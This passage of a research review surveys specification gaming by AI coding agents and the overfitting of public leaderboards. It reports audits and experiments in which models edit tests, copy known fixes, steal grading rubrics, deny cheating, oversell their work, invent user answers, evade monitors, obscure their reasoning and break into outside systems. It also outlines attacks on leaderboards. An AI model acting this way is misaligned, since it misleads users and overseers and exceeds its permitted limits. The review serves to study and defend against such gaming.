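Overall success went from 83.2 per cent before hardening to 82.8 per cent afterwards. Both figures include runs in which the agent gamed but still produced the correct answer, for instance by copying it. If every gamed run had counted as a success, honest success would have risen from 76.7 to 82.0 per cent. If no gamed run had counted as a success before hardening and every one had afterwards, honest success would have fallen by 1.2 points. Hardening therefore reduced honest success little, if at all, in these tests.

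Hardening a grader can also lower legitimate performance. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests completely, gaming fell almost to zero, but agents also did worse on the original tasks, which they could solve without gaming. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored performance on those tasks. Read-only access reduced gaming well in models that mainly edited tests, but less well in models that wrote code to recognise the tests.

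A training run puts more pressure on a hardened task than a single test does. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes training a coding agent on bugs that developers of public software had already fixed. The Qwen team removed the obvious traces of the published fixes, which is standard practice, but later in training the agent found new ways to retrieve them. Cutting off the network would have prevented legitimate work such as installing software, so the team blocked actions that tried to reach the project's public copy and told the agent why. After reading the agent's records, the team concluded that the blocker had "effectively eliminated" the gaming, but it gave no rates.

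In three case studies, Luo and colleagues found that blocking the recorded exploit was not enough, because an agent could still reach the same protected information by another route. They therefore replayed the old exploit against each repair and then ran fresh agents on the repaired task. After the final repairs, none of those agents reached the protected information, and the auditors judged every pass legitimate.

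Two reports from November 2026 suggest that this kind of maintenance is still necessary. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes agents that found leftover copies of the solution during training and testing, so the developers removed the copies and protected the test files. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes a grader that rebuilds the agent's program from its source code and runs it under an account that can't read the expected results or write the score. Where the tests are public, the grader also uses altered versions with answers the agent has never seen. Neither report gives gaming rates before and after these changes.

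### How a small amount of gaming in the training data can spread

Khalifa and colleagues built a task whose goal is easy to check exactly. The agent must combine several numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file tests the answer. The agent can edit both files, so it can pass by changing the problem or the test. The researchers check the arithmetic separately.

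The researchers first trained eight models on this task by reinforcement learning, rewarding any solution that passed the test. Only two learned to game it. Before applying reinforcement learning to other models, the researchers trained them on about 15,600 worked solutions from o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, a common way to filter such data, but about 1.2 per cent of those had passed by gaming it.

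That was enough to change the outcome for several models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which gamed in over 96 per cent of its final answers. Llama3.1-8B hardly gamed at all. Further runs on smaller models kept the dataset at 2,000 solutions and varied only the gamed share. Models began gaming earlier when that share was larger, so the effect did not depend on having more data overall.

The gaming also carried over to other programming problems. On HumanEval, a standard set of short coding exercises, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions that gamed the tests rose from 3 per cent before training to 38 per cent afterwards. The method changed too, from altering the test to copying in the expected answers.

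MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, whose work Thaman and Khalifa and colleagues summarise, found that Claude models that learned to game coding tasks during reinforcement learning later showed other misconduct in some tests. This included sabotaging safety-related code, cooperating with malicious users and pretending to accept their training. Certain countermeasures reduced these effects. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, reports some misalignment of this kind outside a commercial training setup.

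### Filtering, penalties and monitors during training

Khalifa and colleagues tested several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The most effective was to remove the gamed solutions, fewer than 200 of them, before training began. Gaming stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78 per cent of the problems legitimately, more than with any other remedy. Removing the gamed solutions requires an exact check of the goal, but only once, on a fixed set of data.

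Penalties during reinforcement learning brought gaming below 20 per cent while honest success continued to improve. An honest pass earned 1 point, a failure 0, and a gamed pass between 0.25 and 0.75, depending on the penalty, so gaming always scored higher than failing. Larger penalties also reduced the spread of gaming to other problems, from 38 to 15 per cent on HumanEval. To apply these penalties, the developer needs to detect that the agent has tampered with a file, but doesn't need to know the right answer.

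Instructions worked badly as a training remedy. They suppressed gaming quickly, but the strict version reduced honest success to zero and the milder one left it near 40 per cent.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tested versions of a correction that changes how much each answer influences training. The best version cut gaming from 79.0 to 18.1 per cent in a 4-billion-parameter model and from 75.2 to 16.0 per cent in an 8-billion-parameter model. Honest scores on LeetCode programming problems rose from 11.5 to 20.1 in the smaller model and from 14.0 to 24.5 in the larger one.

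*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that no fixed grader will stay adequate as agents improve. A grader for training should be practical to use at scale, reflect what the user wants and resist gaming. Existing types usually meet two of these three requirements. Software tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to game, but they check only a small part of what users want. Model judges can consider more of it, but a stronger agent learns to exploit them. Expert reviewers reflect what users want and are hard to game, but they are too slow and expensive to use at scale.

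The paper's main experiment deals with cases where hardening is not enough. In a hardened environment, most kinds of suspicious behaviour were no longer associated with a higher pass rate. But agents that looked up a published solution passed 72 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent overall. The Qwen team therefore added a monitor that checks the agent's actions during training and lowers the reward for suspicious ones. After each training interval, a reviewing agent examined recent runs and added any new tricks to the monitor's list.

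On average across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of attempts that passed by gaming fell from 28.57 per cent with the first model to 0.56 per cent with the second, and clean passes rose from 40.22 to 60.53 per cent. The ordinary pass rate, which counts both, fell from 68.8 to 61.1 per cent, so anyone using it to choose between the models would have picked the one that gamed more.

The same monitor set the penalty and measured the result, so a trick it could not detect would count as a legitimate pass. The experiment also compared an updated monitor with no monitor, not with one whose list stayed fixed. It therefore provides clearer evidence for monitoring than for fast updating, although the shortcuts that appeared late in the training of Qwen3-Coder-Next suggest that a fixed list would become outdated.

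A more accurate grader helped in a different task, building web pages. Judges that read the code or looked at still images led agents to write longer and longer code. The Qwen team replaced them with a judge that clicked through the working page in a browser. Code length then stayed stable, and test scores were higher.

### From test rates to ordinary use

Gaming rates depend on the mix of tasks, so comparisons within one test, such as Thaman's before and after hardening, are more informative than the rates themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that o3 gamed 30.4 per cent of the time on one collection of tasks and 0.7 per cent on another (cited by Luo and colleagues). METR suggested that the difference may be partly due to whether the agent could see how the task was scored.

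Nine of EvilGenie's 154 problems had tests that contradicted the instructions or rejected valid answers, a fault inherited from LiveCodeBench. These nine problems produced nine of the 13 cases in which the three commercial agents copied in expected answers. Impossible tasks are therefore not entirely unrealistic, since ordinary test suites contain some by accident. But converting a rate from ImpossibleBench into a rate for everyday work requires knowing how often everyday tasks are impossible, which will vary between users.

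Agents may also behave differently if they suspect they are being tested. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models very rarely wrote that they might be in an evaluation. But a model could suspect this without writing it down, and the researchers could see only part of most models' written reasoning.

Models with low rates in pre-release tests can still have serious problems. After a series of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment as severe as it later found. It has since added tests for those behaviours, including a faulty security exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted bounds.

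## Audits and case reports from frontier AI systems

In the controlled tests above, researchers built tasks that allowed gaming and then counted it. Auditors instead read records of runs done for other purposes, such as measuring a model's ability or repairing a user's code, to see how the model got its results. Audits cover newer models and more realistic work than most experiments do. But they usually lack a comparison group, so an audit can show that a model gamed a task without showing why, or what it would have scored without gaming.

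### METR's evaluations

METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its evaluations, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and tokens to run the evaluations.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code, yet disavowed cheating when asked about it. Telling them not to game the tasks did little. In a comparison that Rogero reproduces, the gaming rate was 80 per cent with the original prompt, 70 per cent when the prompt said not to reward hack, and 95 per cent when it said to use only methods the task's designer probably intended.

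METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 covers February and March 2026. According to Rogero's summary, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark in about 80 per cent of its attempts, using various elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. That figure includes runs in which the gaming failed. METR also found, as Thaman did, that models which behave well on standard tasks may start gaming on harder ones.

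In June 2026 gaming spoiled a measurement altogether. METR (2026) wanted to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines this as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Sol gamed more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. On one task it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate then depended on how METR counted such runs:

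| Treatment of gamed runs | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

Scoring a gamed run as a failure or a success requires an assumption about whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Discarding the run avoids that assumption, but it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. The choice among these three scoring rules changes the estimate by a factor of at least 24, and METR considers none of the figures robust. More runs would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show which rule is right.

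METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. R&D World reports that OpenAI acknowledges in its own system card for GPT-5.6 cases of cheating on tasks and fabricating research results, so METR is not the only source for the main finding.

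These audits and case reports don't show how often models game specifications in ordinary use. METR thinks that prompts and the exact wording of tasks influence how often a model does so. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat the cases in one METR report as examples under particular tasks and setups, not as estimates of how common gaming is.

### Cursor's audit of 731 coding runs

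SWE-bench Pro takes its bugs from public software whose developers have already fixed them, so the answers are often online. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a June 2026 audit by Cursor, which makes coding software and its own model, Composer. An auditing model read the records of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8, without seeing which had passed, and judged whether the agent had retrieved the known fix. By its judgement, the agent had done so in 63 per cent of the successful runs. In 57 per cent of all runs, the agent found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9 per cent, it retrieved the fix from the project's stored history.

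A working programmer would also look for an existing fix, and Jain accepts that some tests should allow this. Looking one up counts as gaming here because the score is meant to measure whether the agent can work out a repair.

Cursor then reran the benchmark with the project history removed and the network closed except for package downloads. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent, a much smaller drop than one might expect from the 63 per cent figure. If the audited runs passed at the 87.1 per cent rate, about 55 per cent of all runs passed with a retrieved fix and 32 per cent passed without one, and METR's usual rule would have given the agent a score of 32 per cent. Since the agent scored 73 per cent when it had to do its own work, it could apparently have solved about three-quarters of the tasks on which it copied.

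The three-quarters figure is rough because the closed setup may have left some routes to the answers open, and it also removed online documentation that an honest agent might use. Still, the rerun is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in these audits, and it shows that the share of gamed runs is a poor indicator of how much gaming inflates a score.

The inflation also distorted comparisons between models. At their highest effort settings, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, by 14.8 points in the open setup but by 6.0 in the closed one, so more than half of the apparent progress disappeared. Cursor has an interest in the result because Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, and Cursor has one. But its own Composer 2.5 lost 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, the largest drop in the study.

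SWE-bench's maintainers had already removed the later history from their task files, but Cursor's copies predated the fix and still included that history.

An unusual score can sometimes reveal a flaw in a benchmark. Adams, Patankar and Martin report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the SWE-bench Pro score of a model in training at the AI developer Poolside jumped 20 per cent over a weekend, to about 64 per cent, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard. Its scores on other benchmarks showed no such jump. The team soon traced the increase to project history left in the task files. Comparing scores across benchmarks exposes this kind of flaw only when the other benchmarks don't share it.

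### Sessions with real users

People who use a coding agent for their own work rarely score it, but the agent can still make its work look better than it is. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published a study, which Rogero cites, of 8,600 coding sessions. The sessions came from a public collection called SWE-chat and from Transluce's own staff. Transluce used a model to check them for overselling and monitor evasion. Overselling means telling the user that work is more complete, or better checked, than the record supports. Monitor evasion means weakening a review of the agent's work without the user's permission. These behaviours count as specification gaming only if we treat the user's approval as the score.

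Transluce called a case severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8 per cent of SWE-chat sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9 per cent. In one session, the tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. The agent invented sixteen answers and recorded them as the user's decisions.

With rates this low, small errors by the judge can greatly distort the results. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of clean sessions and missed nothing, about half of the flagged sessions would be false alarms. The same error rate would hardly change Cursor's 63 per cent. To guard against false alarms, Transluce had a second model generate a defence of the agent before confirming a severe case, and people checked samples by hand. The judge probably also missed some cases, because it was poor at detecting what an agent had left out.

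The sample is also uneven. One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that user's instructions contained explicit review rules for an agent to break. Different models worked on different tasks, so the data can't be used to rank the models.

Some misconduct may leave no evidence in a transcript. METR (2025) released a set of transcripts for testing monitors that read them, and warned that some kinds of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) are probably undetectable from transcripts. Many of the examples METR produced by prompting are also rather obvious, so a monitor that catches them could still miss subtler cases.

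### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

The goblin habit mentioned earlier involved no test and no apparent plan. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reconstructs its history. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the check. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but did not consider this especially alarming.

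Mentions of goblins and gremlins became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions. On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as other responses did. OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned them.

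That explained the habit under the Nerdy prompt, but the model also mentioned the creatures without it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, although only Nerdy outputs earned the reward. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Developers then use some of the model's outputs as fine-tuning examples, which makes such mentions still more likely. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and further checks found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

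A made-up example shows how a small bias can grow this way. Suppose that 1 per cent of outputs mention a goblin, that developers pick those outputs for fine-tuning 1.5 times as often as others, and that each new model reproduces the proportions in its data. After five rounds about 7 per cent of outputs mention goblins, and after ten rounds about 37 per cent. Collecting more outputs in each round wouldn't prevent this growth, because the bias favours the same kind of output every time.

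OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins even more than GPT-5.4, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI resorted to an instruction in its coding agent, Codex. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* quotes the instruction as forbidding talk of such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

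OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks, which provides good evidence for the biased reward. The evidence for the loop is weaker because GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so its goblins could have come from the reward, the reused outputs or both. Training one model with the reused outputs and another without them would distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI describes no such experiment.

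### When a model recognises a test

An evaluator tests a model to predict how it will behave elsewhere. If the model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it, the prediction fails. Suppose a model games 10 per cent of tasks when it takes the work to be real and none when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test half the time, the evaluator will measure a gaming rate of 5 per cent, and running more tests won't correct the error. If the next version suspects a test 90 per cent of the time and is otherwise the same, the measured rate will fall to 1 per cent, but users will see no improvement.

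Recognising a test can also lead a model to game it more. Rogero describes how Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that it was being tested on the BrowseComp benchmark and searched online for the answer key. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failures. In one of Cursor's runs, an agent couldn't reproduce a bug from 2019 because the installed program already contained the fix. The agent inferred that someone had solved the problem and began searching for the fix. Recognising a test may therefore inflate scores on tests of ability and hide misconduct on tests of behaviour.

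An evaluator can calculate how often a model would have to suspect a test for suspicion alone to explain a fall in misconduct. Suppose misconduct drops from 40 per cent of scenarios in one version of a model to 4 per cent in the next. The new version would have to suspect a test in at least 90 per cent of scenarios and behave perfectly every time it did. Counting how often the model mentions being tested wouldn't show whether suspicion explains the drop, because a model can consider the possibility without changing what it does.

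In July 2026, OpenAI models that were apparently trying to cheat on tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, and of several other victims. OpenAI later used the incident to build an evaluation that checks whether a model exceeds its permitted limits when a task is hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its deployment safeguards, exceeded them in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. But InfoQ (2026) reports that OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests of whether a model can obscure its reasoning. This makes Astra's result hard to judge, because if the model did suspect a test, its written reasoning would be a less reliable way to find out.

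METR had raised this worry in its report on Sol. It found Sol's open misconduct somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and shared it, and had avoided training against the model's written reasoning. Such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. METR added that a later model with far fewer visible faults might concern it more. A low rate of observed misconduct is therefore good news only if the evaluator has a separate reason to think the model isn't hiding anything.

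### Whether more capable models game more often

Rogero concludes that more capable models game in more sophisticated ways, but that the evidence on how often they do it is mixed. Jain found that newer Claude models lost more points in the closed setup, from under 1 for Opus 4.6 to 9.1 for Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual. GPT models showed no such increase in the same setting, where GPT-5.4 lost 3.8 points and GPT-5.5 lost 3.4. ImpossibleBench also found more gaming among more capable models, though Rogero reads the Claude models as the exception. SpecBench found less gaming among more capable models.

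Some of this conflict probably comes from differences between the tasks. To game a task, a model has to pass up or fail at the honest solution, find an exploit and decide to use it. Greater ability makes honest success more likely, which should reduce gaming, but it also makes exploits easier to find. ImpossibleBench's contradictory tasks cannot be solved honestly, so ability helps only with finding exploits. SpecBench's measure, by contrast, also counts the honest failures of weaker models.

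Small models seem to be limited by which exploits they can find. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes attempts to use reinforcement learning to get models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to game coding tasks. The models learned to do this very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

Whether a model uses an exploit probably depends more on its training than on its ability. In OpenAI's results, measured misconduct fell steeply from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, while ability rose. Unless concealment explains most of that fall, a developer can make a model both more capable and less inclined to use exploits.

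Gaming also varies with the effort setting. In Cursor's closed setup, Opus 4.8 lost 5.2 points at its lowest effort setting, 3.8 at high and 9.1 at maximum, so its dependence on leaked answers more than doubled between high and maximum. Cursor also saw more attempts at gaming when it told models to keep working without stopping. Ulurmak and Kurban note that models are hard to compare because organisations use different protocols, judges and numbers of attempts. Two evaluators could rank the same pair of models in opposite orders just by giving them different amounts of time.

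## Records of public leaderboards and benchmarks

A public leaderboard makes scores easier to compare because every entrant takes the same test and the results are ranked. But entrants can usually submit many times, and they can learn a little about the test from each score. With enough submissions, an entrant can reach a high rank without getting better at the task, even if the organiser never publishes an answer.

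### How scores reveal a secret test

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied contests like those on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. The organiser publishes the test questions but withholds the answers. Entrants submit lists of answers and see the score for each list.

If the scores are exact, an entrant can change one yes/no answer, resubmit and see whether the score goes up or down. After at most n + 1 submissions, the entrant knows all n answers. Rounding the scores would stop this, but Blum and Hardt describe an attack that works even when scores are fairly coarse:

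1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least half.
3. Answer each question the way most of the kept lists do.

Suppose the test has 4,000 yes/no questions. Random lists average 50 per cent, and their scores typically vary by about 0.8 percentage points. The kept lists average about 0.6 points above half, so each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any question. The majority vote adds up these small advantages. Blum and Hardt prove that the false gain is of order √(k/n) or more, and for independent random lists it works out at roughly:

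False gain ≈ 0.23 × √(k/n)

With 1,000 submissions, the combined list scores about 61 per cent on this test, whereas the best single random list would score about 52.6 per cent. The same method would score 50 per cent on new questions. The false gain roughly doubles when the number of submissions quadruples, and halves when the number of questions quadruples.

When nobody has tuned a model to a test, the choice of questions adds random error to its score, and using 4,000 questions keeps that error small. An entrant who submits repeatedly can select for models that happen to suit those questions. Adding questions still reduces this effect, although it would not reduce a systematic gap. The organiser has to add them in proportion to the number of submissions.

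### Why a less precise score can be more trustworthy

When Blum and Hardt wrote their paper, Kaggle limited how often entrants could submit and rounded scores to five decimal places. That rounding is far too fine to prevent the attack. With 4,000 questions, the proof that the attack works holds even if scores are accurate only to about 1.6 percentage points.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, repeats an entrant's previous best score unless a new entry beats it by a set margin, in which case it reports the new score rounded to that margin. If the margin is 1 point and an entrant's best is 70, an entry that scores 70.6 gets a 70, and one that scores 71.4 gets a 71. With that margin, the reported score can rise only about 100 times, however many entries the entrant makes, and between rises the entrant learns only that an entry wasn't good enough. That is too little information for the entrant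 to fit the test closely.

With a suitable margin, the error in the best reported score after k submissions on n questions is very likely to stay within order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm. For 4,000 questions, the theorem gives a limit of about 22 percentage points after 1,000 submissions and about 26 after a million, with 95 per cent confidence. These limits are too loose to be very useful in practice, though no method can guarantee an error below order √(log k/n). In Blum and Hardt's simulation of the random-list attack, a version of the Ladder that sets its margin from the data showed only a small bias.

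The Ladder also seems to do little harm to honest entrants. Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the rankings hardly changed. But that contest had shown little overfitting, so the result doesn't show whether the Ladder protects against gaming. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) adapts the method to contests in which entrants predict quantities instead of categories.

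Anyone with several accounts can partly get around the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If the test stays the same size, using eight accounts doubles the possible error.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a method for analysts who have training data of their own and want to check their findings repeatedly against a secret holdout set. For each finding, the algorithm compares the result on the training data with the result on the holdout set:

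- If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, the analyst gets back only the training result.
- If they differ by more, the analyst gets the holdout result with random noise added, and uses up one unit of a fixed budget.
- When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

The threshold is also slightly random. The noise is large enough that replacing any one holdout record would hardly change the answers, so the analyst can learn little about individual records. The required holdout size grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions and roughly the square root of the budget. An analyst can therefore ask a very large number of questions, as long as few of them expose overfitting.

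Dwork and colleagues tested this on invented data with 10,000 attributes, none of them related to the outcome. Their simulated analyst picked 500 attributes that seemed to predict the outcome in both the training and the holdout data, then combined them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the ordinary holdout set was over 63 per cent, although its true accuracy was 50 per cent. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the truth. In a second experiment, 20 attributes were weakly related to the outcome, and the analyst still found a good classifier. The experiments used less strict settings than the proof requires, so its guarantee doesn't cover these results.

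An exact score is a better estimate than a blurred one for a first submission, but after hundreds of submissions the blurred score can be better because it has given the entrant no fine detail to exploit. To set a sensible margin, organisers need to know how uncertain their scores are. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16 per cent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

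### Less overfitting than feared on Kaggle

Kaggle divides each test set into a public part, which determines the ranking during the contest, and a private part, which determines the winner. The difference between an entry's two scores shows roughly how far the entrant fitted it to the public part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compares the two scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

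The study found little overfitting. The busiest contest scored by accuracy had 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 public test items. An attacker who made that many random submissions to a yes/no test of that size could gain about 8 percentage points, but the real entries showed almost no gap between public and private scores. Among the top tenth of entries in the four busiest such contests, two contests showed gaps of about 1 point, in opposite directions. Statistical tests found more gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top entries. However, these tests treated similar entries as independent, and with so many test items even a trivial gap is statistically significant.

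Five of the 34 contests scored by accuracy had larger gaps. One used a non-random data split, and the others had very small test sets, such as 90 public items or recordings from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum, though they say a firm recommendation needs more research.

Blum and Hardt offer one explanation for such results. If entrants use the leaderboard only to check whether their latest entry clearly beats their previous best, they are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves. Kaggle's prizes also depend on the private scores, so an entrant gains nothing by fitting the public part. These contests therefore provide little evidence about leaderboards that have no private test. They also took place before AI agents could write and revise entries on their own.

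Automated searches reuse test data more heavily than people do. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined programs that try many settings for a model and keep whichever scores best on validation data. It found that about 60 per cent of the searches showed no overtuning, its term for a form of overfitting to those data.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for language models that opened in 2023, has no fixed test set to leak. Visitors ask any question they like, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model then gives each AI model a strength that best fits the votes:

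Probability that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 2 million Chatbot Arena contests and 243 models. They found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 in private testing between January and March 2025. According to the paper's conference version, the provider with 27 private versions then published a model that took second place.

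Choosing the highest of many scores selects partly for luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that such a difference is within the scores' margins of error. This is correct, but it supports the researchers' argument, since a company that can choose between the two scores will publish the higher one even if the difference is due to chance.

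The size of the advantage is in dispute. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage, but about 50 points from testing 20 versions in another. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objects that the simulation draws scores from a bell curve and that the width the researchers chose for it determines the result. LMArena's own simulation of identical versions gives a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By a rough calculation, a score has a standard error of about 6 points after 3,000 votes against equal opponents, so the best of 50 equal versions would be overrated by about 14 points, which is close to LMArena's figure. The error also shrinks as new votes come in after release.

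LMArena adds that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is fair if the versions differ in quality, but new votes can't correct for a version that wins votes without being more useful. Willison (2025) quotes an April 2025 statement in which LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Llama 4 it had entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the version Meta had released to the public. Willison also criticises LMArena's first reply to the study for ignoring the main complaint, that companies could pick their best result and withdraw the others unseen.

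Companies can also collect the questions that Arena visitors put to their models, and they receive unequal amounts of this data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of the data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) shared 29.7 per cent. When the researchers entered three versions of a model instead of one, their share of the questions rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent.

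Singh and colleagues tested the effect of training on Arena data by training three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters on mixtures containing 0, 30 or 70 per cent Arena data. The copies beat a reference model on 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 per cent of the questions in ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the Arena. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, they scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. Singh and colleagues had already noted that ArenaHard's rankings correlate at 98.6 per cent with the Arena's, but that correlation was measured on ordinary models and may not hold for one trained on Arena questions. It is also unclear how much of the gain is gaming, since a model that has seen what people ask may serve those people better.

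LMArena denies favouring large companies. It says its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that any provider may test as many versions as the system can handle. It promised to state this policy more clearly and to mark retired models. It also promised that if a provider had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Several of the researchers have an interest in the outcome, as LMArena does, because they work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena.

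### Refreshing the questions

A fixed test becomes less reliable as entrants adapt to it. Replacing the questions makes adapting harder, and the Arena's questions change constantly because visitors keep asking new ones. But Singh and colleagues found that 7.3 per cent of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, so a company with a large store of old questions can partly prepare for the next month's test.

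Changing the questions also makes scores from different periods harder to compare. The share of Arena questions in Russian rose from 1 per cent in April 2023 to 15.7 per cent in December 2024. Singh and colleagues found that the Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 models over the period they studied, although it listed only 47 as retired. When they simulated four models on a changing mix of tasks, withdrawing one halfway through changed the final ranking. The withdrawn model kept a score that mostly reflected the old tasks.

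Some benchmarks add questions that the current best model gets wrong. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) ask whether this keeps producing better models. They assume that developers can always train a model with an error rate of at most ε on the current data. Annotators then find the cases where the model fails and add them to the data, and the developers train another model.

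Suppose each model's error on its data is at most ε, with ε set at 5 per cent. The first model's mistakes make up half the data for the second model, so the second can repeat at most 10 per cent of them. A majority vote among several models is wrong only where at least half of them fail together, and after three rounds its error is of order ε². More rounds may not reduce it further. As the data grow, each old batch of mistakes makes up a smaller share, so a new model can repeat old mistakes and still keep its overall error within 5 per cent. Shirali and colleagues prove that in some cases the majority vote's error never falls below ε²/8.

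Wrong labels make this worse. If the share of randomly labelled cases is larger than ε, the benchmark fills up with them, because no model can get them right consistently. Refreshing a test with unreliable annotators can therefore make it less accurate. A more complicated design that nests three sequences of three rounds lowers the error to order ε³. In simulations of the simple design on images and sentence pairs, the error levelled off above zero even though a perfect score was possible.

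This theory assumes that nobody games anything and that annotators find the model's mistakes perfectly. It shows a limit on using hard new questions to improve models, but that limit does not apply to a test that measures finished models on a fresh sample of ordinary questions.

### Do models score higher on old questions?

If a model has memorised questions from its training data, it should do worse on new questions of equal difficulty. Two studies found signs of memorisation. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared competition problems from before and after each model's training cutoff. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.01 marks higher on the older problems, a significant difference, while o3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored about 0.4 higher. But only a fifth of the problems were new to Gemini, and in some competitions the pattern was mixed or reversed. *Detecting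 Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) found that, in all six models tested, a measure of memorisation was 5 to 15 points lower for test years after the cutoff.

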